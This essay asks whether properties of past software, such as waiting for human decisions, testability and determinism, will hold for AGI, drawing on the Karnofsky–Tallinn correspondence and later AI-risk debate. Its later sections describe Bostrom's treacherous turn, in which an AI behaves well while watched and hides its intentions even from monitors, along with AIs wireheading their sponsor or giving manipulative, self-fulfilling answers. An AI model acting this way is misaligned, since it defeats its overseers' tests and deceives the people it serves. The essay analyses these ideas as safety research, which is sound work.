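# Whether the properties of past software will hold for artificial general intelligence

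## The question, and how trained AI differs from written software

Software so far has mostly waited for instructions, been divisible into separate parts, been open to testing and repair, and stopped on command. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual tasks at least as well as people can, would also run on computers, but how many of those properties it would keep is an open question. In an email on 24 June 2011, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, what properties software has usually had and "which of these properties become incoherent/hard to imagine when applied to AGI". The question comes near the end of their correspondence on the value of early AI safety research (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky thought they disagreed less about this than about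 philosophy and about how people would use an AI.

The question has become harder since then because the way people make software has changed. Developers trained the most capable AI systems of 2026 rather than writing them as they would write a word processor.

### Written programs and trained ones

A program is a set of instructions that a computer carries out. In the same correspondence, Tallinn defined an algorithm as a sequence of instructions that turns an input into an output, and a program as an algorithm that runs using real time, memory and energy. Programmers usually write a program's instructions as source code, which is text in a language that people can read. A specification states in advance what the program must and must not do. For a payroll program, it might include the rule that nobody's tax exceeds their pay.

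Written software is a program whose behaviour follows from instructions written by people or by tools they direct. The definition includes tools because AI assistants now write a good deal of ordinary code, and people can still read that code. A trained system is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers, called weights, that an automatic procedure adjusted using data or rewards.

Spam filters are a small example of the difference. The programmer Paul Graham built one both ways and compared them in *A Plan for Spam* (2002). He began by writing rules. He would look at some spam, notice something typical of it, and write a line of code to test for it. A rule that flags any message containing the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives (legitimate messages wrongly flagged). He kept adding rules for about six months, but the last few percent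 of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules wrongly flagged more legitimate mail.

Then he tried counting. He took about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones and wrote a program to count how often each word occurs in each pile. From the counts the program works out, for each word, the probability that a message containing it is spam. Leaving aside some limits at the extremes, the formula is

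p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

where b and g are the word's counts in the bad and the good mail, and B and G are the numbers of messages in the two piles. The 2 is a deliberate bias in favour of good mail. A word that occurs 40 times in 4,000 spams and once in 4,000 good messages gets 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0005), or about 0.95. When a new message arrives, the program takes the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5. It multiplies the fifteen values of p to get one product, P, and the fifteen values of 1 − p to get another, Q, and the message's probability of being spam is P / (P + Q). Above 0.9, it goes in the bin. On Graham's own mail this filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no good message.

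Some of the clues surprised Graham. The string "ff0000", web code for bright red, turned out to be as good a sign of spam as any pornographic word, though no line of the program mentions it. The two filters therefore have to be corrected in different ways. Someone who dislikes the "click" rule in the written filter can delete that line. In the learned filter, the word "enter" scored 0.91 because it turns up in unsubscribe instructions, and it counted against a message that used it innocently. No line was at fault, since the counting code worked as Graham intended, and changing the score would mean training the filter on different mail.

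The contrast is not absolute. Part of Graham's learned filter is written, since he used trial and error to choose the doubling and the default value for words missing from its table of numbers. Learning from data also does not by itself make a program hard to understand. Anyone can look up "republic" in the table, find 0.99, and trace it to scam letters from Nigeria.

Size and structure contribute much more to that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains how developers make large models. A neural network passes data through layers of simple units, and each weight sets the strength of one connection between units. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network. When the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it, and this goes on for weeks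 or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers then train the model further, partly by reward, which means scoring its outputs and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may reflect people's preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is right. None of the resulting weights has a label like "republic", and according to the report, the inner workings of these models "remain poorly understood".

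*Wasted large language models* (2026) calls code "Software 1.0" and instructions that take the form of a network's weights "Software 2.0", names that the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy popularised in 2017. European law draws nearly the same distinction. According to the European Commission's *Recital 12*, part of the preamble to the EU's AI Act, the legal term "AI system" should exclude programs that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". But the same recital counts systems that reason from hand-encoded knowledge as AI, and many of those consist entirely of written software.

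### What "general" adds

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and, independently, to Shane Legg, who suggested it in 2001 as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's description of AGI includes the ability to "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when their makers built them. Developers of a spam filter or a chess program can define the task and what counts as doing it well in advance, but developers of an AGI cannot list its tasks, since a system confined to a list would not be general.

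Some critics see this as a flaw in the concept. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects that any list of tasks is open-ended and that "comparable to a competent human" has no fixed meaning across tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that without an agreed set of tasks and an agreed way to combine the results, "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot define anything. These objections are fair against anyone who wants a definite threshold for AGI. They matter less for Karnofsky's question, which depends mainly on the list being open-ended, and the critics agree that it is.

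For some properties, it matters how capable a system must be to count as AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises Hendrycks and colleagues' standard as the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Tallinn's 2011 standard was a system that outdoes the best human teams at every intellectual task, including programming. An operator could hope to check the work of a system that met the first standard, but it is much less clear who would check the work of one that met Tallinn's.

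### Three questions, and three things that can happen to a property

Arguments about whether a property will carry over tend to conflate three questions: whether ordinary software had it, whether today's trained systems have it, and whether AGI would have it. People who reason straight from decades of well-behaved office programs to AGI skip the trained systems in between. Reasoning from a current chatbot's faults requires assuming that AGI will come from the same sort of training. That assumption may well be right, but it needs its own argument. In 2011, Karnofsky instead thought people would probably work out the decisive algorithm themselves and then run it on better hardware than a brain.

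In the simplest case, a property of past software persists in trained AI. Software has always been easy to copy, and a trained model is a file of numbers that can be copied just as easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall them.

A property can also fail, meaning that it still makes sense to ask whether software has the property, but the answer has changed to no. Determinism is the property that the same input and starting state always give the same output, and software testers have long relied on it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that machine learning systems break this assumption, because the same input may give a different output if the program picks its output partly at random or if the developers have retrained the model since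 the last run.

The remaining possibility is that the property stops having a clear meaning, as Karnofsky's word "incoherent" suggests. One example is the property "the program meets its specification". According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a component that learned its behaviour from data has no complete specification, and for most inputs nobody knows the right output. Testers call this second difficulty the oracle problem. Without a full specification to compare the component with, the claim that it meets its specification is neither true nor false. An AGI's specification would presumably be even less complete, because nobody can list its tasks.

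A property that has failed calls for a different response from one that has lost its meaning. Engineers can often restore a failed property, though with some trade-off. For example, much of the lost repeatability returns if they hold the source of random numbers fixed and leave the weights unchanged. But if a property has lost its meaning because the system has no specification, no similar adjustment will restore it, and somebody has to write a specification or find another standard for judging the system.

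### Five beliefs about bugs

Most people who have never written a program still know something about bugs, but their knowledge comes from written software. Writers who explain AI to a general audience complain that this knowledge misleads readers. Five beliefs in particular are sensible about written software but wrong, or nearly wrong, about trained systems.

1. Faults come from mistakes in the code. In a trained system they mostly come from the data, and usually from the combined effect of a great deal of it. FineWeb, one popular collection of training text, runs to about 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need some 85,000 years to get through it, so nobody knows everything that is in there.
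2. Careful study of the code will find the fault. When a model makes an error in reasoning, its developers cannot follow the steps back to the passages of data responsible. They make an informed guess and train again.
3. A bug, once fixed, stays fixed. Retraining may remove the bad behaviour from every prompt the testers tried and leave it waiting behind one that they didn't.
4. The program does the same thing every time. In principle this still holds if the input and the settings are exactly the same. In practice an added question mark can change the answer, and most companies introduce some variation on purpose.
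5. If the customer states the requirements first, developers can build something that meets them. Developers can get a model to speak English or write code. They do not know how to guarantee that it will never, for any user, recommend a crime.

All five are generalisations about ordinary software, and they can fail for distributed systems (programs spread over many machines), for parallel code, where several processes run at once and the outcome may depend on which finishes first, and for software that both depends on and affects what people do. Working programmers would add that some bugs appear only when a particular input is run on particular hardware, that a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and that the test used to declare a program correct may itself contain the mistake. So on the fourth belief, and to some extent the third, trained AI differs from written software in degree. The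 change in the second seems deepest, because even a badly written program has instructions that a patient person can read and usually follow to the point where things went wrong.

### Whether a trained system is software at all

Some writers conclude from observations like these that AI is not software. They grant that it runs on computers and that people use software to make it, but the same is true of digital wedding photographs, and people blame poor photographs on the photographer rather than on a bug. On this view, the code that trains a model is software, but the resulting model is something else. Nobody set its parameters by hand or specified its features in a list. When it misbehaves, its developers train it further or reword their prompts rather than editing instructions line by line.

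Unlike a wedding photograph, weights process whatever input arrives, so they are much more like a program than a photograph is. A better comparison is with chemistry and the body. A person is made of chemical processes, and a chemical remedy sometimes helps, but chemistry is a poor guide to why somebody changed jobs. Similarly, engineers can sometimes fix a model's problem in the code, for instance by adding a step that keeps values in range when training becomes numerically unstable, but the code usually explains little about why the model gave one answer and not another. The comparison is about which level of description is useful for prediction, and it doesn't deny that people are made of chemistry or that models run on code.

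The reply is that a trained system is still ordinary code running on ordinary machines. To get an answer from a neural network, a computer runs a program that multiplies and adds stored numbers, and even the randomness comes from a routine that somebody wrote. Software has never had to be predictable, readable or written by people to count as software. Tallinn's definition counts both Graham's learned filter and his rule about "click" as programs. Lai and Spring state the official view in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, written for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency: "AI is a type of software system."

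Lai and Spring have practical reasons for insisting on this. An attacker who wants to change a model's outputs can search for an input that does so, but it is often easier to break into the server through a well-known flaw in the conventional code around the model. Lai and Spring therefore want AI developers to do what other developers should already be doing, such as using programming languages that prevent common memory errors and giving each known vulnerability a public identifier. They concede that these practices would leave some problems unsolved, such as inputs designed to make a car's vision system misread what is in front of it.

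The reply is right about what a trained system is, so trained systems share the properties of past software that come from the machinery, such as being easy to copy and being at risk on a badly secured server. Other properties existed because somebody had written the behaviour down, and calling a trained system "software" does not give it those. The US standards institute NIST takes much the same position in its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. The framework describes AI systems as sitting inside more traditional applications and recommends existing security guidance for them. It then lists what is new or worse: greater opacity, failures that are harder to predict, immature standards for testing, and difficulty in "determining what to test".

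## Arguing from software's past to AGI

The simplest reason to expect AGI to keep the properties of past software is that software has kept them so far. Karnofsky argued this in his 2011 correspondence with Tallinn, who disagreed. They were trying to settle how much good the Singularity Institute was doing. Tallinn supported this charity, which worked on making a future AGI "Friendly", meaning that its goals would suit human interests. If AGI behaved much like the software people already had, the Institute's research would matter little.

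### The default expectation

They argued mostly about whether AGI would act on its own. A tool, in Karnofsky's sense, works out the best action and reports it to a person, as Google Maps does with a route. An agent works out an action and carries it out itself. In an email of 22 June 2011, part of Karnofsky and Tallinn's exchange, Karnofsky argued roughly as follows:

1. Nearly all software to date works as a partner to people. It makes predictions and suggestions and lets people examine them. It acts on the world only if somebody connects it to something that acts, and people don't do that until they are very confident that it is safe.
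2. Software of this kind is the most useful to people and the safest for them.
3. Most software has been easy to build this way.
4. So a tool is the right default expectation for AGI, and anyone who expects something else has to explain why AGI must inherently work differently.

The argument relies on more than a count of past programs, because it gives usefulness, safety and ease as reasons why developers built tools. If those were the reasons, developers should keep building tools for as long as they last, and a critic can ask whether each would hold for AGI. Safety looks doubtful, because people could usually judge a program's suggestion before acting on it, but the two men had just agreed to discuss an AGI that outdoes the best human teams at everything, and people might be unable to judge its suggestions. Ease depends on how developers build the system. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts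 on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained that if a program works out the best action in a separate step, programmers can have it display that action instead of carrying it out. He thought most or all modern software had such a step. Nobody writes the steps of a trained system, so its developers can't assume that they will find one.

In the 2012 post, Karnofsky also weakened the opening premise, writing that practically all software "can (and usually does) run as a tool". His example was Watson, IBM's quiz program, which spoke its answers on the television show *Jeopardy!* but could as easily have displayed its candidate answers with a score for each. Programs that act without asking anyone don't refute this version, but it supports less because being able to run a program as a tool doesn't mean people will.

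His conclusion also requires too much of critics. Someone who expects AGI to be an agent because agents will make more money has a reason to reject the default, whether or not AGI "inherently" has to be an agent.

Karnofsky and Tallinn each thought the burden of proof lay with the other side. Tallinn had said in May that intelligence had already transformed the planet, so anyone who thought the Institute's work could not be useful had to prove it. In law, the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and it usually reflects which mistake would be worse. Karnofsky advised donors and worried about research that later tools would make obsolete. Tallinn put the probability of people dying in an AGI disaster in double digits and compared his position to having a terminal disease. These concerns are reasons for how to act under uncertainty, not evidence about how AGI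 will work.

### Four conditions and "too many ANDs"

Karnofsky's email was a reply to one that Tallinn had sent earlier that day. Tallinn granted that a tool AGI was possible, "just like an asteroid strike is", but said that Karnofsky would have to show four things before using it as an argument against the Institute's work:

- It is overwhelmingly likely that the first AGI will be a tool.
- It is very unlikely that anyone will use it, by accident or on purpose, to create another AGI.
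- The part of it that makes predictions will have no side effects on the world.
- Nothing significant in the Institute's current work will apply to it.

Karnofsky used the argument from past software to answer the question about the first AGI. He thought people would hold back from creating another one if it was unsafe, because the tool they already had would be powerful enough to get them what they wanted. He also saw no danger in the tool's predictions, since a program that compares several actions has to estimate the results of each without performing it, much as people do. Tallinn had already called the predicting function "a rug" with all the potential problems swept under it, because by their own definition it contained an AGI. Karnofsky agreed that none of the Institute's work would apply.

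Two days later, Tallinn restated the position, suggesting that Karnofsky was at least 99% sure that the first AGI would be a tool AND that it would have no side effects AND that nobody would use it to create an AGI of another class. Tallinn applied a heuristic he called "too many ANDs", which by itself was enough for him to put the chance of all three below 10%. He thought other evidence probably brought it under 1%.

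If the three conditions are independent, their probabilities multiply. At 90% each, the probability that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%. For the combined probability to reach 99%, each condition would need a probability of about 99.7%, the cube root of 0.99.

The same arithmetic is a problem for Tallinn's figure. Three equally likely, independent conditions have a joint probability below 10% only if each is below about 46%. So joining three conditions with AND gets him to 10% only if he already thought the conditions were, on the whole, less likely than not, which is a judgement about AI.

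The conditions are probably not independent. A developer cautious enough to build a tool would also be more likely to check it for side effects and refuse to let it build an agent. Tallinn noticed a similar link, writing that if Karnofsky could show the other three things, the one about the Institute's work would probably be true as well. For three conditions at 90% each, the joint probability can be anything from 70%, if no two ever fail together, to 90%, if they always fail together. Dependence can therefore raise the joint probability, but not to 99%, because a conjunction is never more likely than its least likely part. Dependence could also lower the joint probability, since a more powerful tool may be more tempting to turn into an agent.

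Karnofsky replied that the summary wasn't exactly his position. He thought it most likely that narrower AI would make the Institute's work obsolete before anyone built an AGI. He also saw a strong possibility that the whole framework was wrong and the conversation would seem silly in 50 years. He gave most of the remaining probability to tool AGI. He also objected to the heuristic, arguing that anyone can restate any prediction as a conjunction of indefinitely many claims. He thought the Institute's scenario required many questionable things to be true together, and he made this one of the three main objections in his 2012 post.

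He was right about the heuristic, because splitting a prediction into parts doesn't make it less probable. "The nine o'clock bus will come" requires a driver who woke up, an engine that started and an open road, and it may still be 95% likely. Splitting is useful here because it makes people estimate the probability of each part, which shows that much of the disagreement was about what people would do with a tool AGI once they had one. Both men's doubts may also have been justified, since a low probability for tool AGI doesn't imply a high one for the Institute's scenario.

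### When a track record supports the next case

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much confidence an unbroken record should give. Suppose that every case has the same unknown chance p of success, and that at the start every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n successes and no failures, each value of p has a weight proportional to pⁿ. The chance that the next case succeeds is the weighted average of p, which comes to

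(n + 1) / (n + 2).

Ten successes give a probability of 11/12, or about 92%. A hundred give about 99%, and a thousand about 99.9%. Programmers have written far more than a thousand programs, so if nearly all of them had some property, the next one would seem almost certain to have it too.

But the formula assumes that p is the same for every case, so the new case must come from the same process as the old ones. We can't infer what is in one urn from a thousand white balls drawn from another. Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise, then added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident than the rule allows. Knowing why something happens can also make us less confident that it will happen again, if the reason is about to stop applying.

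A small extension shows how much this matters. Let q be the probability that AGI is drawn like past software, and suppose that if it isn't, the chance of its having the property is 50%. The overall chance is then

q × (n + 1)/(n + 2) + (1 − q) × 0.5.

With q at 0.5, this comes to 74.95% for a record of 1,000 programs and 75% for a record of a million. The extra 999,000 well-behaved programs add 0.05 percentage points, while raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 adds five. For a record as long as software's, nearly all of the disagreement therefore has to be about q.

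### "Reference class tennis"

A reference class is the set of past cases used to predict a new one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky's 2012 post and, in the exchange that followed, complained about what he called "reference class tennis." He said that the economist Robin Hanson compares AI with the farming and industrial revolutions, and so expects many AIs competing at living standards near the bare minimum. He said that the inventor Ray Kurzweil compares it with technologies that improve exponentially, and expects continued benefits. Karnofsky compared it with software that gives people advice.

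Yudkowsky gave three signs that people are playing reference class tennis. First, there are many possible reference classes, and each player has a favourite. Second, the new case differs more from the members of the class than they differ from one another, if they form a natural class at all. Third, the player cites the class to end the discussion, because "it always happens like that". He thought Karnofsky had done only a little of the third. Yudkowsky preferred his conversations with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which they supposed a particular design and tried to work out what it would do.

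Karnofsky answered that normal software development had repeatedly dealt with the difficulties Yudkowsky was raising. One of them was that a computer may represent the world in ways people can't recognise. Karnofsky couldn't have made sense of a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but its developers had built a display that showed him what he needed. He said developers in general had found it faster and safer to try a program, look at the results and improve it than to prove it safe before running it. He asked why AGI should be different, and for examples of existing software where trying and improving had failed and something closer to proof in advance had been necessary.

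A reader suggested cryptographic libraries and the Space Shuttle's navigation software, which are both good examples. In either, one mistake may do great damage before anybody can correct it. Tallinn thought the same was true of AGI, and had called its sudden arrival a one-way transition that people could neither steer nor reverse. Trial and error works well for web pages because a bad one does little damage.

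The charge that Karnofsky was playing "reference class tennis" didn't show that his inference was wrong. An inference from past software to AGI fails if the two are too dissimilar, which Karnofsky disputed, but it doesn't fail because someone favours one comparison or defends it stubbornly. Yudkowsky's preferred method, careful reasoning about a system's design, also has a weakness. In 2012 nobody knew which design would lead to the most capable systems, and careful reasoning about the wrong design is a poor guide too.

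A better way to choose a reference class is to ask what caused the property in past cases. All software is a fair class for predicting that AGI will be easy to copy, since trained systems are also stored data. But programmers could trace a fault to a line of code only because somebody had written that line. For that property, the short record of trained systems is a better guide than millions of hand-written programs. Because the right class can change from one property to the next, "software" is too broad a class to answer Karnofsky's question for every property at once.

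### How a good record can reverse

Even a long record from a suitable class can mislead if whatever produced the record stops working. The best-known argument of this kind appears in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from chapter 8 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines some years of accidents, in which a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires at innocent people. Investigators blame errors of judgement by the AI, engineers make the systems smarter, and accidents become rarer. People conclude from real data that smarter AI is safer. A team working on general AI then tests its system in a sandbox (an isolated environment), finds that it becomes more cooperative as it becomes more intelligent, and releases it, with disastrous results.

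Bostrom's explanation is that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". Tallinn had quoted a version of this line to Karnofsky in May 2011. Weak systems do harm mainly by making mistakes, and more intelligence means fewer mistakes. But a system that has goals its makers would reject, and is smart enough to understand its situation, has a reason to behave well for as long as they can switch it off. The "treacherous turn" is Bostrom's term for the moment when it no longer needs to behave well.

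He also describes an AI that at first behaves well without any pretence. Its goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. Initially, the only way to do this is to give useful answers, be pleasant and earn money, and it gets better at all of these as it improves. Then it becomes capable enough to find a more reliable method, which is to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. The earlier tests went well because this harmful option was still out of reach.

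Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, considers whether testing can show that an AI is safe. Sceptical theists answer the problem of evil by saying that suffering which looks pointless may serve some good beyond human understanding. Danaher, a legal scholar, thinks Bostrom reasons in the same way when he denies that we can infer that an AI is safe from the fact that it seems safe. Danaher describes two responses. One is to treat the idea as absurd, since it implies that a self-driving car or IBM's Watson might already be concealing its abilities, and since refusing to infer safety from a safe record is David Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, applied to AI. The other is to accept the idea and be much more worried than Bostrom seems to be, to the point of shutting down existing AI research. One reason Danaher gives for finding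 the second more persuasive is that behaviour in a test environment is a narrow sample from which to infer a superintelligence's ultimate goals.

The comparison with Hume seems weak. Hume's doubt applies to every regularity, while Bostrom gives a particular reason for this one to break, because the system under test may gain something by passing. Auditors have a similar problem, which is why they trust surprise inspections more than announced ones, and that doesn't make auditing absurd. But Danaher is right that testing is pointless if every possible result fits the theory, so anyone who accepts Bostrom's argument should say what would count as evidence of safety.

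Suppose that a safe system passes every test, and that an unsafe one fails any given test with probability s, independently of the others. Then passing n tests multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − s)ⁿ. If s is 1%, passing 300 tests cuts those odds about twentyfold, but if s is one in a million, it barely changes them. In these terms, Bostrom's claim is that s may fall towards zero as systems become more capable, so the most useful evidence is evidence that helps estimate s.

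The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel in effect expects s to stay high. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* quotes him arguing in 2016 that a system with limited resources will find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". This is plausible for a system that has to keep up an elaborate story, but less so for one that only needs to recognise a test and behave normally until it ends.

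How suddenly AI systems become able to deceive also matters. Danaher reports that Bostrom accepts there may be a brief period before an AI realizes it should hide its intentions, but thinks it could then quickly hide that realization too, even from people monitoring its internal workings. If the ability develops slowly over many generations of systems, some early attempts at deception should be clumsy enough for operators to catch. Years of careful searching without finding any would then be evidence of safety.

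Some people who used to repeat Bostrom's argument now cite language models as evidence against it, because these fairly general systems mostly do what people ask and do not seem to be waiting for a chance to act against them. This behavior is good evidence of what models are like when they are too weak to plan a deception. It is much weaker evidence about more capable successors, since Bostrom also predicts that weaker systems will behave well.

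### Scoring the chess prediction

Karnofsky's forecast that AGI would be a tool is hard to evaluate. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* is a discussion of it on the Effective Altruism Forum from about eleven years after the debate. One participant was tempted to "call it a wash", but thought that Karnofsky's narrower claim, that AI need not be an agent, had predicted the systems of the day. Another thought that AI was by then heading toward exactly the kind of agents the Institute had worried about.

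Karnofsky made another inference from software's past that is easier to check. In his exchange with Tallinn, on 15 May 2011, he considered whether an AGI might come from a program that taught itself. He accepted that a program could in theory learn superhuman chess by trial and error, because a programmer who knows the rules can simulate the whole game. He thought that learning general intelligence this way would require a perfect simulation of the real world, which seemed infeasible. He also thought that anyone who wanted a program to write better AGI code than people could would probably have to understand and formalise general intelligence first, because otherwise the program could not tell which changes were improvements. As historical evidence, he said that superhuman chess programs had come from "humans writing the right algorithm themselves" and running it on fast hardware, as had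 the overwhelming majority of useful superhuman programs.

This account of the past was correct. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched enormous numbers of positions and judged them largely by criteria that its designers had worked out with help from strong players. The best chess programs of 2011 still worked in much the same way.

In December 2017, Google's DeepMind announced AlphaZero. Its developers gave it the rules of chess but no human games or advice about good play. It played against itself, adjusting the weights of a neural network to predict which moves were promising and who would win. After some hours of training on very many chips, it played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest hand-written chess programs, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Critics objected that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish, but in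 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network for judging positions. The pattern Karnofsky had cited lasted less than seven more years.

AlphaZero didn't refute his claim about AGI, since he had allowed that chess might be learnable in this way. The leading models of 2026 are a better test. Their developers built them without formalising general intelligence or simulating the world, by pre-training them on a vast record of human work and then training them by reward.

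Karnofsky was partly right. The best models did not start from bare rules as AlphaZero did, people wrote the learning procedure, and better hardware mattered a great deal. But he expected the makers of an AGI to understand its decisive algorithm. In the trained systems that have come closest to AGI, the abilities are in weights that nobody wrote, so his inference from past software failed on this point. The record he relied on came from a time when learning from data was too weak and too expensive to compete at most tasks. Each new hand-written program added to that record but did not make those conditions any more likely to last.

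### Karnofsky's revision in 2016

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published before AlphaZero appeared, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had moved from scepticism about work on AI risk to supporting it. His main reason had more to do with experts' views than with the technology. In 2012, he had thought that relevant experts didn't support the Institute's views because they had strong counterarguments, probably including the difference between tools and agents. Then he moved to San Francisco, met more people who worked on AI, and found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject, without necessarily having a concrete reason for dismissing it. When *Superintelligence* came out, he saw no AI researcher answer it with an argument like his.

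His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, adds a technical reason. He had learned more about deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). He now thought reinforcement learning might make it much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Both methods also seemed to make it extremely hard to achieve the kind of transparency he had assumed was generally possible. He had known of these possibilities before but had thought both unlikely.

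This weakens the 2011 argument, because he no longer assumed that tools would be the easy thing to build, though they might still be useful. Without transparency, part of the case for their safety also fails, since people were supposed to examine a tool's suggestions before acting on them.

He would also now be less inclined to treat a lack of expert endorsement as evidence against an argument. If an unusual idea had failed to catch on, he would need less persuading that people had ignored it rather than refuted it.

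Karnofsky did not give up the tool approach entirely, but he saw "a greater risk that this approach will prove infeasible" than before. He still thought that trying things and adjusting them based on the results was a powerful way to make progress, and that much of the effective altruism community, which had been early to take AI risk seriously, underrated this. He also still thought it unwise to bet on an idea just because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaw. He was not certain he had been right to change his mind, and he remained quite sympathetic to people who held his old views.

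## Whether AGI would wait for human decisions

Almost every program waits for someone to start it, but far fewer wait for approval before each later action. Once started, a washing machine fills, heats and spins without further approval, while a route planner only shows a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky predicted that AGI would be a tool, by which he meant that a person would decide whether to act on each result, as with the route planner.

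### Two instruction sets

In 2012 Karnofsky expressed the difference between tools and agents as two short sets of instructions, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces. Both start by calculating which action, A, would maximise some parameter P, given existing data D. An agent's second step is "Execute Action A." A tool instead summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, its likely intermediate outcomes, and which other actions would also give high values of P.

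A tool that recommends actions and an agent that takes them share the step that requires all the intelligence, which is working out what to do. As long as programmers can separate this step from what follows, as Karnofsky thought they usually could, they can choose whether the system shows people its results or acts on them. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence itself involves listing possible actions and scoring them before doing any of them. If so, programmers could build any AGI as a tool.

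Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an "Oracle AI", a question-answering system that the Singularity Institute had discussed. He took an oracle to be an agent locked in a box, or one whose goal was to answer questions helpfully, whereas his tool would have no goal. Nobody would have to restrain it, because it would contain no instruction to act, and he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. It could still misread a question and rank the wrong option first.

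### The "Google Maps AGI"

Karnofsky had sketched such a program in pseudocode (code written for people to read) in an email to Tallinn on 18 May 2011. He called it the Google Maps AGI. It works like this:

1. `construct_utility_function(process_user_input())` turns the user's request into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how well it meets the request. Karnofsky assumed that it would understand people about as well as a person does.
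2. A `foreach` loop goes through `$all_possible_actions`, a fixed list.
3. For each action, `prediction_function($action,$data)` predicts the outcome, using a fixed dataset larger than any person could process.
4. The utility function scores the predicted outcome.
5. An `if` statement compares the score with the best one so far. If the new score is higher, the program stores it along with the action.
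6. When the loop ends, `report($leading_action)` displays the winning action in parts, with predictions for different times and assumptions.

Suppose three routes to a station take 25, 18 and 31 minutes, and someone wants the fastest. A program scores them −25, −18 and −31. It stores the 25-minute route, replaces it with the 18-minute one, skips the 31-minute one and displays the stored route. If a programmer replaced the display command with one that steered the car along that route, the program would be an agent.

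Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function had to do anything beyond the abilities of people and computers at the time. When he asked Tallinn which function worried him, Tallinn named the same one. Tallinn had already asked what such a system would do with a really hard question, such as whether a given program will ever halt, and what would guarantee that working on it had no harmful side effects. In their first conversation, he had imagined a machine converting the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or test an answer. Karnofsky and Tallinn's correspondence shows that Karnofsky pictured a mathematical formula applied to stored data, which would not acquire hardware. Tallinn's worry makes sense for a predictor that can start new computations or experiments. The pseudocode does not specify which kind of predictor the function would be.

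Tallinn also worried about what people might attach to the finished tool. Without any change to the tool, a "trivial 'master' program" could repeatedly query it for the data packets to send to the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then send them. Karnofsky agreed that such a loop would probably be easy to add, though he somewhat doubted that a program limited to sending packets could achieve as much as a well-funded, able-bodied person. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong added that the tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent, because the best plan for reaching a goal makes full use of the owner's resources, including the AI.

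Karnofsky was less worried because he didn't expect people to want software that acts without waiting for their decisions. Hooking Google Maps up to a car, he wrote, was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". It wasn't easy, but companies spent years and billions of dollars on it, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities.

### The fatal cure

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky objected that the sketch left out the difficult parts. He counted four "magical" components, meaning that nobody had said how they would work: understanding what the user wants, modeling the world, picking a plan and explaining it to the user.

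The planner can't go through every possible action. If a plan has 20 steps and ten options at each step, there are 10²⁰ plans, and a computer checking a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years. Real programs take shortcuts, so their answers depend on which plans they find as well as on the request. Yudkowsky's example was Rubik's Cube. Researchers needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves, and nobody can do this unaided. A tool that improved on their work would have to do original research and write its own code, not just apply a formula.

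Explaining a recommendation is also difficult. The full explanation of why Deep Blue recommends a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool AGI outputs a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, its users may be unable to check that the protein will even fold as predicted. They might then require plans that people can understand, but Yudkowsky thought this requirement would cause new problems.

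He took an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that he will soon die of it, that nothing can be done, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the report will lead the patient to despair and kill himself, bringing about the death it forecast. The disease will then be gone at no cost, so the answer gets a perfect score.

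Changing what the program maximises doesn't obviously help. Yudkowsky thought that a program rewarded for accurate explanations could produce prophecies like this one, while a program rewarded only for good results might tell a useful lie. A program that maximised the user's happiness might talk him into taking drugs.

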